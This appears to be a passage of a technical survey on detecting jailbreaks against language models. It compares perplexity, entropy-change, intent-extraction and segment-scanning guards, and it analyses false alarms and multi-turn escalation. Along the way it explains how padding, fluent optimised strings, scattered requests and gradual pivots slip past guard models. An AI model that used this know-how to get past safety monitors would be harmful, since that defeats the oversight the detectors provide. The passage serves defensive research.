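They then tested an adaptive attacker who optimised the strings for low perplexity as well as for their effect on refusals. The search had trouble achieving both, and the attack weakened as more weight was put on low perplexity. Just before it became ineffective, almost all the strings passed the whole-input filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. This was encouraging evidence for the windowed filter, although it depended on the search methods available in 2023.

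Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. A small group that ended in repeated punctuation, left over from the start of the search that generated them, scored below 18. The researchers excluded these prompts because they did not weaken refusals, but their low scores show how easily repetitive text can pass a filter that flags only high perplexity.

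The comparison set contained about 175,000 harmless prompts, some of which had perplexity scores ten times as high as the attacks. High scores were most common among single words and short phrases, especially those with code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or words from other languages. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" rises from 137 to 1,045 when one letter is added at the end, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the typo. Some one-word messages, such as "Continue", had no valid score because calculating perplexity requires an earlier token to predict from.

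Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. The attacks were long because each combined a complete request with an added string, while many of the most surprising harmless prompts were very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set and wrongly flagged only one or two of roughly 26,000 harmless prompts, as calculated from the reported scores. This false-alarm rate is far lower than the one Jain and colleagues found, but the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so live traffic would probably produce more errors.

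The 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set had perplexity similar to that of ordinary text, and the classifier missed all of them. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks. Irrelevant padding is usually readable too, so there is little reason to expect these filters to catch it.

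### Following entropy along the prompt

Newer automated attacks produce fluent text. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) links the growing interest in low-perplexity attacks to the number of defences that filter high perplexity. But a fluent string may still differ from the text before it, so a detector can look for a change partway through the input.

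Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, do this with the cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The rule keeps a running total of scores:

new total = max(0, previous total + new score − allowance)

An alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. Because of the allowance, the total falls toward zero unless scores stay high. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long stretch of low scores doesn't delay a later alarm. The following example uses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4.

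| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The isolated high score at token 3 raises the total only briefly, but the run of high scores starting at token 6 triggers the alarm at token 9. The total was last zero at token 5, so the detector estimates that the change began at token 6. With no allowance, the alarm would trigger one token earlier, but the estimated start would move back to token 3.

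The scores need a baseline, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues take from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that come before the user's message. They find the median entropy of its tokens and the median distance from that value, scaled to be comparable to a standard deviation. Each token in the user's message then gets a score:

score = (its entropy − median entropy) ÷ scaled median distance

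An ordinary message should produce scores that fluctuate around zero, while an added string that keeps the entropy high will raise their total. The calculation adds very little computation because the main model already produces the probabilities, though customers of a closed model may not have access to them.

For each of six open models, the researchers used 1,012 attack prompts from five automated methods and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have a similar range of perplexity. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. Whole-input perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51, a result more or less guaranteed by matching the prompts on perplexity. Windowed perplexity scored between 0.77 and 0.91 with the best window size for each model, and the cumulative sum scored between 0.82 and 0.91.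 Windowed perplexity did better than the cumulative sum on one model, Vicuna-7B.

Most of the improvement seems to come from accumulating scores, and entropy may not be the best score to accumulate. On Llama 2 7B, the cumulative sum reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.82 with entropy and 0.87 with surprise. Judging tokens one at a time gave 0.70 and 0.73. The paper still uses entropy because the system prompt provides a convenient baseline for it.

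False alarms remain a serious problem. A separate test on Llama 2 7B used 724 attacks and just under 800 harmless prompts, and made the harmless prompts progressively more surprising. The table gives the results at the threshold with the best F1.

| Perplexity of harmless prompts | Cumulative sum: recall | Cumulative sum: false-positive rate | 15-token windows: recall | 15-token windows: false-positive rate |
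|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to attacks | 84% | 29% | 82% | 37% |
| About twice as high | 83% | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| About three times as high | 84% | 18% | 100% | 99% |

The cumulative sum handles unusual but harmless text much better, but even its lowest false-positive rate is too high to justify blocking prompts on this signal alone. The researchers deliberately chose difficult harmless prompts, so the rate in ordinary traffic could be much lower.

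Another test excluded one type of attack when setting the threshold, then measured performance on that type. F1, which had been higher than for windowed perplexity, fell to about the same level, between 0.45 and 0.49. AUROC fell much less, so part of the drop in F1 probably reflects the smaller share of attacks in each test, which lowers precision.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using the detector to decide which prompts to send to a guard model. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, this avoided 42% of the calls to the original Llama Guard, while recall fell from 85% to 82%. But an attack padded with repeated text could keep the detector's total near zero and never reach the guard, because the detector responds only to a sustained rise in entropy, and repetition tends to make a model more certain of the next token.

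The standard remedy is to keep a second total with the sign of each score reversed, so that a sustained fall also triggers an alarm. The paper does not test this two-sided rule, and its attacks are all optimised strings attached to a request, so it is unknown how well the rule would detect padding. Fluent irrelevant prose might not change either total much.

Other detectors use this rule or a similar one. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to the risk scores of conversation turns. *TERM* (2026) accumulates a related signal based on how evenly the model spreads its attention while writing its answer. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) looks for changes across a stream of separate prompts, using the model's internal states instead of entropy.

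### Following entropy through the layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally makes its prediction from the last one. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) also applies the model's final prediction step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. The paper uses the resulting provisional prediction at each layer to calculate an entropy for every token in the prompt.

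They do not use a cumulative sum or a baseline from the system prompt. They measure whether entropy tends to rise or fall along the prompt. One statistic, which they call monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in a chosen direction. Another, Kendall's τ, compares every pair of tokens:

τ = (rising pairs − falling pairs) ÷ all pairs

If four tokens have entropies of 4, 3, 3.5 and 2, two of the three steps fall, so the monotonicity for a downward trend is 0.67. Of the six pairs, one rises and five fall, so τ is −0.67. The chosen direction depends on the model, since harmful prompts produced a downward trend in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but an upward one in Gemma 7B.

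The researchers compared three collections of harmful prompts with two of harmless ones. At a layer about 69% of the way through the model, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 for both Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. Kendall's τ varied less across models, from 0.75 to 0.80. It did worse at the last layer, particularly for Gemma, where it fell to 0.46. The researchers conclude that the useful signal is mainly in the trend and in the middle layers. However, in their supplementary results, average entropy at the last layer separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well for Llama and Qwen, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92.

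The signal failed when the harmless prompts were hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble attacks. The average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma. Both values are below 0.5, so the statistic tended to rank the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues describe their method as a diagnostic, not a finished detector, and conclude that it responds more to a prompt's structure than to harmful meaning. They have yet to compare it with simple measures such as prompt length, which might account for some of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The study also included no padded prompts, and padding changes both the length and the structure of a prompt.

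## Irrelevant text and the search for the actual request

None of the filters described so far would catch a chapter of a novel pasted in front of a tax question. The chapter is padding only because it is irrelevant to the question, so a filter has to check for relevance.

The definition of irrelevant text amounts to a removal test. If x is the message and x − s is the message without passage s, then s is irrelevant when

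request(x − s) = request(x) and good answer(x − s) = good answer(x)

Both conditions are necessary. Deleting a spreadsheet row doesn't change a request to add up a column, but it does change the total.

The test can mislead when a message contains the same information twice. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy in two places, the test marks each mention as irrelevant because the other remains, but deleting both could lead to dangerous advice. A filter would have to delete one passage at a time and retest the rest, and the order of deletion would affect which passages remain.

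### The removal test on ordinary messages

Suppose a tenant pastes in a 40-page lease and asks how much notice she must give. The answer depends on a clause on page 12 and a definition on page 2, so the other 38 pages are irrelevant to her question. If she had asked whether anything in the lease was unusual, all 40 pages would be relevant.

Retrieval-augmented generation puts irrelevant text in prompts by design. A product may attach five documents to a question because it can't tell in advance which one contains the answer, and four may be useless. If none of the five contains the answer, a good reply says so. Deleting any one document leaves that reply unchanged, so the test marks each as irrelevant, even though the model had to read all five to justify the reply.

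An anxious patient might write two thousand words about her health since childhood and end by asking about a rash. A doctor may need only the line about a drug she started three weeks ago, but recognising that line takes medical knowledge, and a filter looking for words about skin would miss it. Her description of her fear doesn't help with the diagnosis, but a good answer would still respond to it, so whether that passage is irrelevant depends on what the answer is expected to do.

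Some messages contain several unrelated tasks, such as translating a menu, fixing a spreadsheet formula and suggesting a birthday present. None of these is irrelevant, because deleting any of them would change the request. A filter that looks for passages unconnected with the rest would wrongly classify them as padding. This error is a safety problem when one of the tasks is harmful, because a filter that identifies a harmless task as the request will classify the harmful one as padding.

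### Why the filter needs the request first

All these judgments started from a known request, but a filter receives only the message. In a long message, the filter must set aside the irrelevant text to find the request, but it can't determine which text is irrelevant until it has identified the request.

One method is to let the model answer, trace which passages influenced the answer, and treat the rest as irrelevant. This applies the removal test to the model's actual answer instead of a good one. Removing each of 50 passages in turn takes 51 runs of the model, including the first run with every passage present, and the filter can't act until the model has already answered. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considered this approach for prompt injection and rejected it because legitimate text also influences the answer, so influence alone can't separate wanted from unwanted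 text.

Geng and colleagues instead tell a model to follow any instructions it finds in an attached document, have it write a single token, and then delete the text that received the most attention. They report that this reduced the success rate of injections to nearly zero and took about 1.8 seconds for a document of several thousand tokens. The method suits prompt injection because the application already knows the user's instruction and an attached document normally contains no instructions of its own. In stuffing, the request and the padding come from the same person in the same message, so the method would tend to delete the request.

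A product's interface can sometimes separate the request from the other text, for example by having one box for the question and a separate button for attaching files. This works only if the user puts the request in the box, which an attacker may not do.

### Isolating the request

Chen and colleagues estimated how much a perfect method would help by using long inputs in which they already knew where the harmful text was, information a real filter would not have. Hiding everything except the harmful text from six guard models raised average recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of filler visible instead, recall fell to 24.0%. Finding the right passage therefore recovers much of the lost recall, but choosing the wrong one is worse than hiding nothing. Hiding text probably disturbs the guards in other ways too, because they still flagged 24.0% of the inputs when they could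 not see the harmful text.

The cheapest way to look for the request uses the sentence embeddings described earlier:

1. Split the input into segments.
2. Choose a candidate request, such as a sentence containing a question or a command.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the candidate and each segment.
4. Treat segments below a threshold as irrelevant and add up their share of the input.

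If 45 of 50 equal segments fall below the threshold, the filter reports that 90% of the input is irrelevant. The operator can flag the message or send the remaining five segments to a guard model.

The weakness is that similarity measures shared subject matter, while the removal test depends on whether a passage affects the answer. In the lease example, the definition on page 2 may share almost no vocabulary with the question. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* provides some indirect evidence that embeddings capture a text's subject better than its bearing on another text. In one task, a detector based on sentence embeddings had to decide whether a passage supported an answer. It scored an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.56, about the same as guessing, and did no better on short inputs. On long prompts, the same embeddings recognised harmful subjects fairly well, with AUROCs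 of 0.76 and 0.81. The evidence is indirect because the detector compared each input with stored examples instead of comparing segments with a request.

An adaptive attacker could also choose filler on the same subject as the request, which a similarity filter would accept as relevant. Chen and colleagues found that such filler reduced guards' recall by 2 to 4 percentage points less than unrelated text did. An attacker who evaded the filter this way would therefore lose a little of the benefit of dilution, but probably not enough to matter.

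Another approach is to ask a language model what the user wants. In *SAID* (2025), a model extracts the main goals of the prompt. If the prompt is too long, the system splits it and collects the goals of each part. It then adds a fixed safety reminder to each goal, submits the result to the model, and rejects the original prompt if the model refuses any of them. This requires no training, but the number of goals grows with the number of parts, and each goal is another chance of a mistaken refusal.

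*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) gives the whole conversation to a model that explains the user's apparent intent and then votes on whether that intent is malicious. Unless one verdict leads by at least two votes, the system resubmits the query with the competing explanations. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains the main model to work out the intent before it answers, so it doesn't need a separate analyser.

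These methods should work better the more accurately they identify the user's intent, and *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) tested this. Its defence scores each token by how well it matches that intent and uses the scores to build shorter versions of the prompt. Scoring tokens by intent protected models better than scoring them at random and separated jailbreaks more clearly from harmless prompts. The attacks in that comparison wrapped a request in templates without changing it, so the defence had an intact request to find.

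A model used to state a prompt's intent still has to read the padding, which may mislead it as easily as the model it protects. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to defences that rely on recovering the hidden intent, because they depend on the same kind of interpretation that the attack is designed to manipulate. Splitting the prompt, as *SAID* does, should reduce dilution, but it introduces the difficulties of segment scanning.

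### Compression trained to keep the intent

Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *SecurityLingua*, use a small model trained to delete everything except the request. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, a language model that reads text without writing any, gives each word a probability of being worth keeping.
2. The system keeps the words with a probability above 0.5.
3. It puts them into the system prompt as a statement of what the user wants.
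4. The main model receives this statement along with the complete original prompt.

The compressor can output only words from the prompt, so unlike a model writing a summary, it can't invent text. It can still give a false impression by leaving out a word such as "not".

To create training pairs of full prompts and bare requests, Li and colleagues had large language models shorten long prompts or add context to short requests. GPT-4o refused to shorten nearly three quarters of the harmful prompts, so they gave those to less restrictive models. A program then matched each pair word by word to label which words the compressor should keep. After discarding the pairs with the most invented words or the poorest matches, they had about 221,000 examples, a little over half of them harmless.

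They tested the system and six alternatives on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using four kinds of attack from an existing benchmark. One alternative was the perplexity filter discussed earlier. Another, SmoothLLM, answers several altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. Erase-and-check tests many variants of the prompt and rejects it if any variant looks harmful. The other three were a trained jailbreak classifier, a check of the prompt by the main model before it answers, and no defence. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged across the three models, and GPT-4's results on four sets of harmless exam questions.

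| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Exam questions refused | Average exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | – | 69.7 |
| Perplexity filter | 21% | 8.3% | 69.5 |
| Main model checks first | 10% | 0% | 71.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 7% | 4.1% | 58.0 |
| Trained classifier | 6% | 2.1% | 68.6 |
| Erase-and-check | 4% | 3.8% | 69.3 |
| SecurityLingua | 1% | 0% | 72.0 |

Most of the room for improvement came from one automated attack, which succeeded 78 to 93% of the time without a defence and 3 to 5% of the time with SecurityLingua. The hand-written jailbreaks in the benchmark failed even without a defence, so they provide little evidence of how well any of the methods work.

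The system also added little overhead, averaging 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt. SmoothLLM added about 4,260 tokens and Erase-and-check about 9,000. When their checks ran one after another, SmoothLLM added 2 seconds and Erase-and-check added 4.2.

The zero refusal rate is weak evidence about false alarms in practice. Exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so the test contained few of the hard negatives that cause them. The higher exam score came mainly from a set of maths problems, on which GPT-4 went from 50.5 to 57.5, while the other three scores rose by a point or less. The compressor may have helped by restating the problem, but one test is not enough to establish that.

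The results are also weak evidence about stuffing. The 32 added tokens were about 11% of the original prompt, so the prompts averaged about 290 tokens, or less than a page. The encoder can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so Li and colleagues split longer prompts into chunks. They trained the compressor on pairs built around requests, so it is unclear what it would keep from a chunk of only filler. If it kept a few words from each of a hundred chunks, the statement of intent would itself be long and confusing. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and no attack was designed to defeat the compressor.

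### When the compressor drops the harmful part

If a guard reads only a compressed version of the prompt and the main model receives the original, a request that the compressor dropped reaches the main model unchecked. Giving both the compressed version prevents this, but honest users then lose whatever else the compressor dropped, such as a definition on page 2 of a lease.

SecurityLingua avoids both problems by keeping the original prompt. If the compressor misses the harmful part, the main model can still detect it and refuse, as it could without the defence. The outcome could still be worse than having no defence, because the system prompt would describe the user's request as harmless. Developers often train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's message, so a mistake there may influence the response more than the same words elsewhere. The published tests don't isolate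 this effect.

Yin and colleagues show why no later step can repair the loss. Let f be the procedure that extracts a shorter representation, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be two prompts that differ in some feature φ that matters for safety. If

f(Q₁) = f(Q₂) but φ(Q₁) ≠ φ(Q₂)

then any procedure that works only from the extracted version receives the same input for both prompts and can't reliably restore φ for each. For example, two messages might both reduce to "summarise this report", although one also contains a dangerous question. A guard that reads only those three words has no way to tell them apart, however good it is.

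Yin and colleagues treat information lost while extracting the request from a prompt as a warning sign. One model extracts a structured version of the request, another rebuilds the request from that version alone, and a third checks whether anything important is missing. The system also checks the original prompt directly. To reduce the delay, the main model starts writing its answer while these checks run, but the system withholds the answer until they finish. With the open model Qwen2.5-72B running the checks, the success rate of attacks on a standard jailbreak benchmark fell from 29.3% to 10.0%. The system wrongly flagged 2.2% of prompts in a collection of ordinary instructions and 1.6% in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

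Those false-positive rates may not hold for long inputs. A sensible reconstruction of the tenant's message would leave out 38 pages of the lease, and the third model would have to decide whether those pages contained anything important. This is the removal test again, and the model would need to know the request to apply it.

### Checking every segment

With segment scanning, the filter runs a guard model on each segment of the input and flags the whole input if any segment looks harmful. The filter doesn't have to separate the request from irrelevant text, and only padding in the same segment can dilute a harmful passage.

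Guards need this help because their developers design them for short text. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists a maximum input of 1,200 tokens for its own guard and 1,024 or 2,048 for most others. Some guards accept far more, but they aren't necessarily accurate at that length, and benchmark scores rarely show whether they are. According to Chen and colleagues' inventory, the seven benchmarks used for HaloGuard have average prompt lengths of 11 to 131 words, so strong results on them are weak evidence of how a guard handles a forty-page prompt.

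The simplest way to make a long input fit is to truncate it, discarding whatever exceeds the limit. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that cutting the beginning loses the earlier context and cutting the end loses the most recent text. In either case, the main model reads text that the guard has not checked.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* shows how much the effect of truncation depends on the type of input. One part of the guard it examines reads only the first 256 tokens. On inputs containing a retrieved passage followed by a question and an answer, truncation removed both the question and the answer from more than 60% of medium-length inputs and from every long one. It did little harm on long prompts about harmful subjects, because the subject ran through the whole prompt and the opening was about as revealing as the middle or the end. A benchmark of such prompts would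 make truncation look safe, but the harmful text may be only a small part of a padded input.

Dividing the input into segments leaves nothing unread, though a boundary may cut a harmful sentence in two. Overlapping segments reduce this risk. If each segment has w tokens and the next one starts s tokens later, an input of n tokens, longer than one segment, needs

number of segments = (n − w) ÷ s, rounded up, + 1

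and any passage of up to about w − s tokens appears whole in at least one segment. With segments of 1,024 tokens that start 512 tokens apart, an input of 10,000 tokens needs 19 segments. The guard reads nearly twice as many tokens as the input contains, and every passage of up to about 512 tokens appears whole somewhere.

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives an example that needs less computation for the same input. It uses segments of 4,096 tokens that start 2,048 tokens apart, so four passes are enough. But those segments are more than three times as long as the guard's maximum input, so some dilution may return. Because scanning adds delay, the report recommends it mainly for reviewing traffic afterwards, not for checks that must finish before the model answers.

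The filter then has to combine the scores. Suppose one of 50 segments scores 0.95 for risk and the other 49 score 0.02 each. The average is about 0.04, so averaging dilutes the risky segment, which scanning was meant to prevent. The highest score is 0.95, and comparing it with a threshold is equivalent to flagging the input if any segment exceeds that threshold.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* uses the average of the two highest scores, so a single mistaken score has less effect. In the example, that average is 0.49, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss a harmful passage confined to one segment. The guard in that study also had trouble with long inputs because its stored examples were all short, and the internal signals from long inputs looked unlike any of them. Its average AUROC for harmful content across two models fell from 0.74 on short inputs to 0.55 on long ones.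 Adding longer examples raised it to 0.72, and reading the signals every 256 tokens, instead of only at the end, raised it to 0.83.

Chen and colleagues tested scanning on a larger scale, with six guard models and non-overlapping segments. On the longest inputs, the average F1 score rose from 40 to between 76 and 78, depending on segment length. On the shortest inputs, scanning slightly lowered F1. They therefore built a system that checks the whole input first and scans it only if the guard finds nothing, using a segment length chosen for inputs of that size.

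| Six-guard average | Whole input only | With segment scanning |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the main benchmark | 65 | 82 |
| False-positive rate on the main benchmark | 17% | 29% |
| Recall on two collections of long attacks | 74% and 65% | 100% and 81% |

The guards had to process up to 2.9 times as many tokens. Two of NVIDIA's guards gained an average of 40 points across five benchmarks, while PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs well, gained nothing. Scanning also helped when Chen and colleagues repeated the tests with real conversations, source code or Chinese text as the surrounding material.

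They also tried strengthening the guard's attention to the passages it already singles out, without dividing the input. This method reached an F1 of 76 with a false-positive rate of 22% and used at most 1.8 times the original number of tokens. It requires access to the guard's internals, whereas scanning works with any guard.

### False alarms across many segments

Every additional segment is another chance of a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless input of 50 segments is

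1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

or about 39%. To keep the rate for the whole input at 1%, the guard could wrongly flag only about 0.02% of segments, or one in 5,000. A stricter threshold can achieve that, but at some cost in recall.

The errors are correlated because segments of one document share a subject, a style and a language. If a guard misclassifies one page of a toxicology textbook as a request to poison someone, it will probably make the same mistake on other pages. Overlapping segments also share some of the same words. The rate for whole documents can range from 1%, if each document's segments are either all flagged or all passed, to 50%, if no document ever contains more than one error.

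More realistically, suppose that 10% of harmless documents concern sensitive subjects, and that the guard wrongly flags 9.1% of their segments, compared with 0.1% in other documents. The average across all segments is still 1%. If each document has 50 segments, the guard flags 99% of the sensitive documents and 5% of the others, or about 14% overall. This is far below 39%, but the false alarms fall mainly on people such as toxicologists and crime novelists, and the guard may flag almost every long document they send.

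Chen and colleagues measured how false positives grew with the number of segments. The ranges in the table cover different segment lengths, and the last column shows the false positive rate that independent errors would produce from the same starting rate.

| Segments | Measured false-positive rate | Rate if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 21–22% | 46% |
| 16 | 28–31% | 91% |
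| 64 | 35–44% | Over 99% |
| 256 | 58–64% | Over 99% |

The measured rates are much lower than they would be if errors were independent, but correlated errors are only part of the reason. Each input combined a harmless sample from a safety benchmark with filler from Wikipedia, and the researchers had already removed any filler that a set of guards considered unsafe. The filler was therefore much less likely than the samples to cause false alarms, so adding more of it raised the rate slowly. Real documents have had no such screening, but ordinary messages are probably less provocative than benchmark samples, so the starting rate of 14% is likely too high for them.

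An operator can reduce the number of segments by removing exact duplicates first or by using longer segments. False positives also matter less when a flag only leads to a closer check instead of blocking the message.

### Meaning spread over several segments

Scanning works only if at least one segment looks harmful by itself. An attacker may split a request so that each segment is harmless and only the combination is dangerous. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes such attacks and suggests that scanning catches them. That is doubtful, at least for the strongest versions, because a rule that flags unsafe segments won't trigger if every segment looks safe. Overlapping the segments helps only when the parts of the request are close enough to fit inside one segment.

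Longer segments keep more parts of a scattered request together, but they also let irrelevant text dilute it more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, segments of 128 or 256 words gave the best average results, depending on the length of the input. But each harmful input contained a single labelled sample in one place, so the tests could not measure how much scanning misses when a request is scattered. An operator worried about scattered requests may need longer segments than those results suggest.

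Yin and colleagues address scattered requests by examining how the parts of a prompt fit together. Their system reduced the success rate of attacks that hide a request in code-like structures from 15.2% to 0.1%. This result is encouraging for requests divided within one message, but the system has to rebuild the whole request, which becomes harder as the surrounding text grows.

Splitting a message can also make harmless text look harmful. A woman might paste in months of threatening messages from a former partner and ask whether she should go to the police. Most segments would contain the threats without her question. The same problem arises when a history teacher asks how a propaganda leaflet persuaded its readers, because a segment containing only the leaflet gives the guard no sign that he wants it analyzed.

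Attaching the user's question to every segment would restore the missing context. This is easy in a product that keeps the question separate from attached files, but elsewhere the filter must first find the question, which scanning was supposed to avoid. A partial alternative is to read the guard's internal signals at intervals during a single pass, as in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*. Each reading can reflect all the earlier text but misses anything that comes later, including a question at the end. If the attacker spreads the request over several turns, the filter also needs the earlier messages, however it divides the current one.

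## What counts as a harmful pivot

A harmful pivot is the point in a previously harmless conversation when the user begins to seek dangerous help. A detector has to distinguish it from ordinary changes, because people also move between subjects, explain themselves late and ask for more detail as they learn. The subject, the user's apparent purpose and the harm an answer could do are easy to confuse because they often change together, but they can also change separately.

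### Topic, purpose and harm

The topic is what the conversation is about. The apparent purpose is why a reasonable reader would think the user wants the answer. The possible harm is the damage someone could do with the answer, whoever asked for it.

| Conversation | Topic | Apparent purpose | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe, then a tax return | Changes | Stays harmless | Stays low |
| How a medicine works, then how to harm a relative with it | Stays the same | Becomes harmful | Rises |
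| A letter to a neighbour, then a ruder version | Stays the same | Becomes hostile | Stays low |
| How locks work, then how a locksmith opens one without a key | Stays the same | Stays harmless | Rises |

The recipe and tax return examples show that a conversation can change topic without becoming harmful, and the medicine example shows that it can also become harmful while staying on the same topic. A filter that compared each message's sentence embedding with those of earlier messages would probably flag the first kind of conversation and miss the second, since embeddings mainly capture subject matter.

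Changing the topic can make a harmless purpose clearer. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user with a harmless purpose starts with one of 398 harmful-looking questions. The user then follows up in one of seven ways, such as giving a reason, rephrasing the question, objecting to a refusal or switching to a related subtopic. The researchers count the switch as a clarification because it shows what the user was after. A filter that treated every such switch as a harmful pivot would penalise users for clarifying what they want.

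*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the task roughly the same and varies the purpose. Each set contains a harmless request, a malicious one, and a dual-use one, which could serve either purpose. A detector that looked only at the topic would have little basis for telling the three apart.

Of the four conversations in the table, only the one about the medicine is clearly a harmful pivot. The letter is rude, but helping with it is hardly dangerous. The locksmith's case is debatable, because the answer becomes more useful to a burglar, but nothing suggests that the user is one.

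Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a scale with five levels instead of a yes-or-no judgment:

1. a harmless request
2. a sensitive but harmless request
3. a conversation heading in a harmful direction
4. a disguised request for harmful help
5. an openly harmful request

Their model answers normally at levels 1 and 2, gives a limited answer at level 3 and refuses at levels 4 and 5. It assigns a new level after each user message, using only the conversation up to that point. The table applies the scale to three invented conversations.

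| User message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradual escalation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sensitive but harmless | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the gradual case, the pivot comes at message 4 if a harmful direction is enough and at message 6 if only a request counts. An alarm at message 4 would be on time by the first definition and two messages early by the second, so a claim that a detector recognises pivots early means little unless we know where the pivot is. It seems sensible to start being careful at level 3 and to refuse at level 4, which is how Miah and colleagues use these levels.

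Escalation alone doesn't make a conversation harmful either. The same study includes 600 conversations that lead step by step to a request that sounds alarming but a safe model should answer. These are hard negatives for a pivot detector because they escalate like an attack but end in a harmless request.

### How much of the conversation a detector must see

*Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) sorts 45 published attack methods by where the harmful intent lies. It may lie in the order and content of the messages, in a strategy that the attacker revises after each reply, in several related versions of one conversation, or in separate sessions whose results the attacker combines. One method can belong to several categories. Two reviewers working independently classified 40 of the 45 methods the same way and settled the other five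 by discussion.

The classification matters to defenders because it determines what a monitor has to read. The study distinguishes monitors that see one turn, a whole session, or several linked sessions. A more accurate classifier won't help if the evidence is outside the text it receives.

A sudden harmful request after harmless talk takes the least conversation history to detect. If the last message states the request in full, a guard model can judge that message alone. Adding the earlier turns may make the guard less accurate, given the dilution that Chen and colleagues measured in long inputs. The guard needs the earlier turns only when the message depends on them, for example when the user asks for "the same thing" with one detail changed.

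Gradual escalation is harder to detect because each message differs only slightly from the one before. Suppose a conversation's risk score starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.1 with each of the next seven user messages. It ends at 0.8, but a detector that looks for a jump of 0.3 between neighbouring messages never raises an alarm. To catch the escalation, a detector has to compare the latest message with the start of the conversation or track the total change. The final request may be explicit enough to recognise by itself, but the model may already have revealed a lot of harmful information by then.

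Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that the intent behind such escalation is usually clearest when a monitor reads the whole session. They are less consistent about attackers who revise their strategy as they go. In their discussion, they say that recognising these attacks commonly requires the whole session, but in their overview of methods, they list a single turn as enough for many of them. This may be because some of these attackers keep restating the same goal, so one message may reveal it even though the changing strategy is visible only in the history.

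In another form of pivot, the last message asks the model to rework earlier, harmless material. The user might ask it to turn a description into instructions, or an ordinary letter into one meant to deceive its reader. The request and the earlier material may each look harmless alone, so the harm is detectable only from the two together. Two turns could be enough, but which two isn't known in advance, so truncating the history may remove one the detector needs.

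An attacker can also divide a harmful goal into questions that each look innocent. Strictly speaking, such a conversation has no pivot, because the attacker's purpose was harmful from the start. A detector can at most find the point where the answers, taken together, begin to suggest that purpose.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs that threat researchers at Cisco Talos recovered from attackers, found that attackers split risky work across sessions and files, so no single conversation contains all the evidence.

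The user's purpose may also become clear too late. In one of the Talos cases, a user asked for software to test the defences of a home network. The real targets emerged only as the work went on, and the model objected more and more strongly, but it had already supplied the basic tool. A monitor that recognised the purpose when the model did would have been too late to prevent that help.

### Cisco's tests over several turns

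*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Depending on the model, 2.19% to 64.91% of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 7.89% to 88.30% of the multi-turn attacks.

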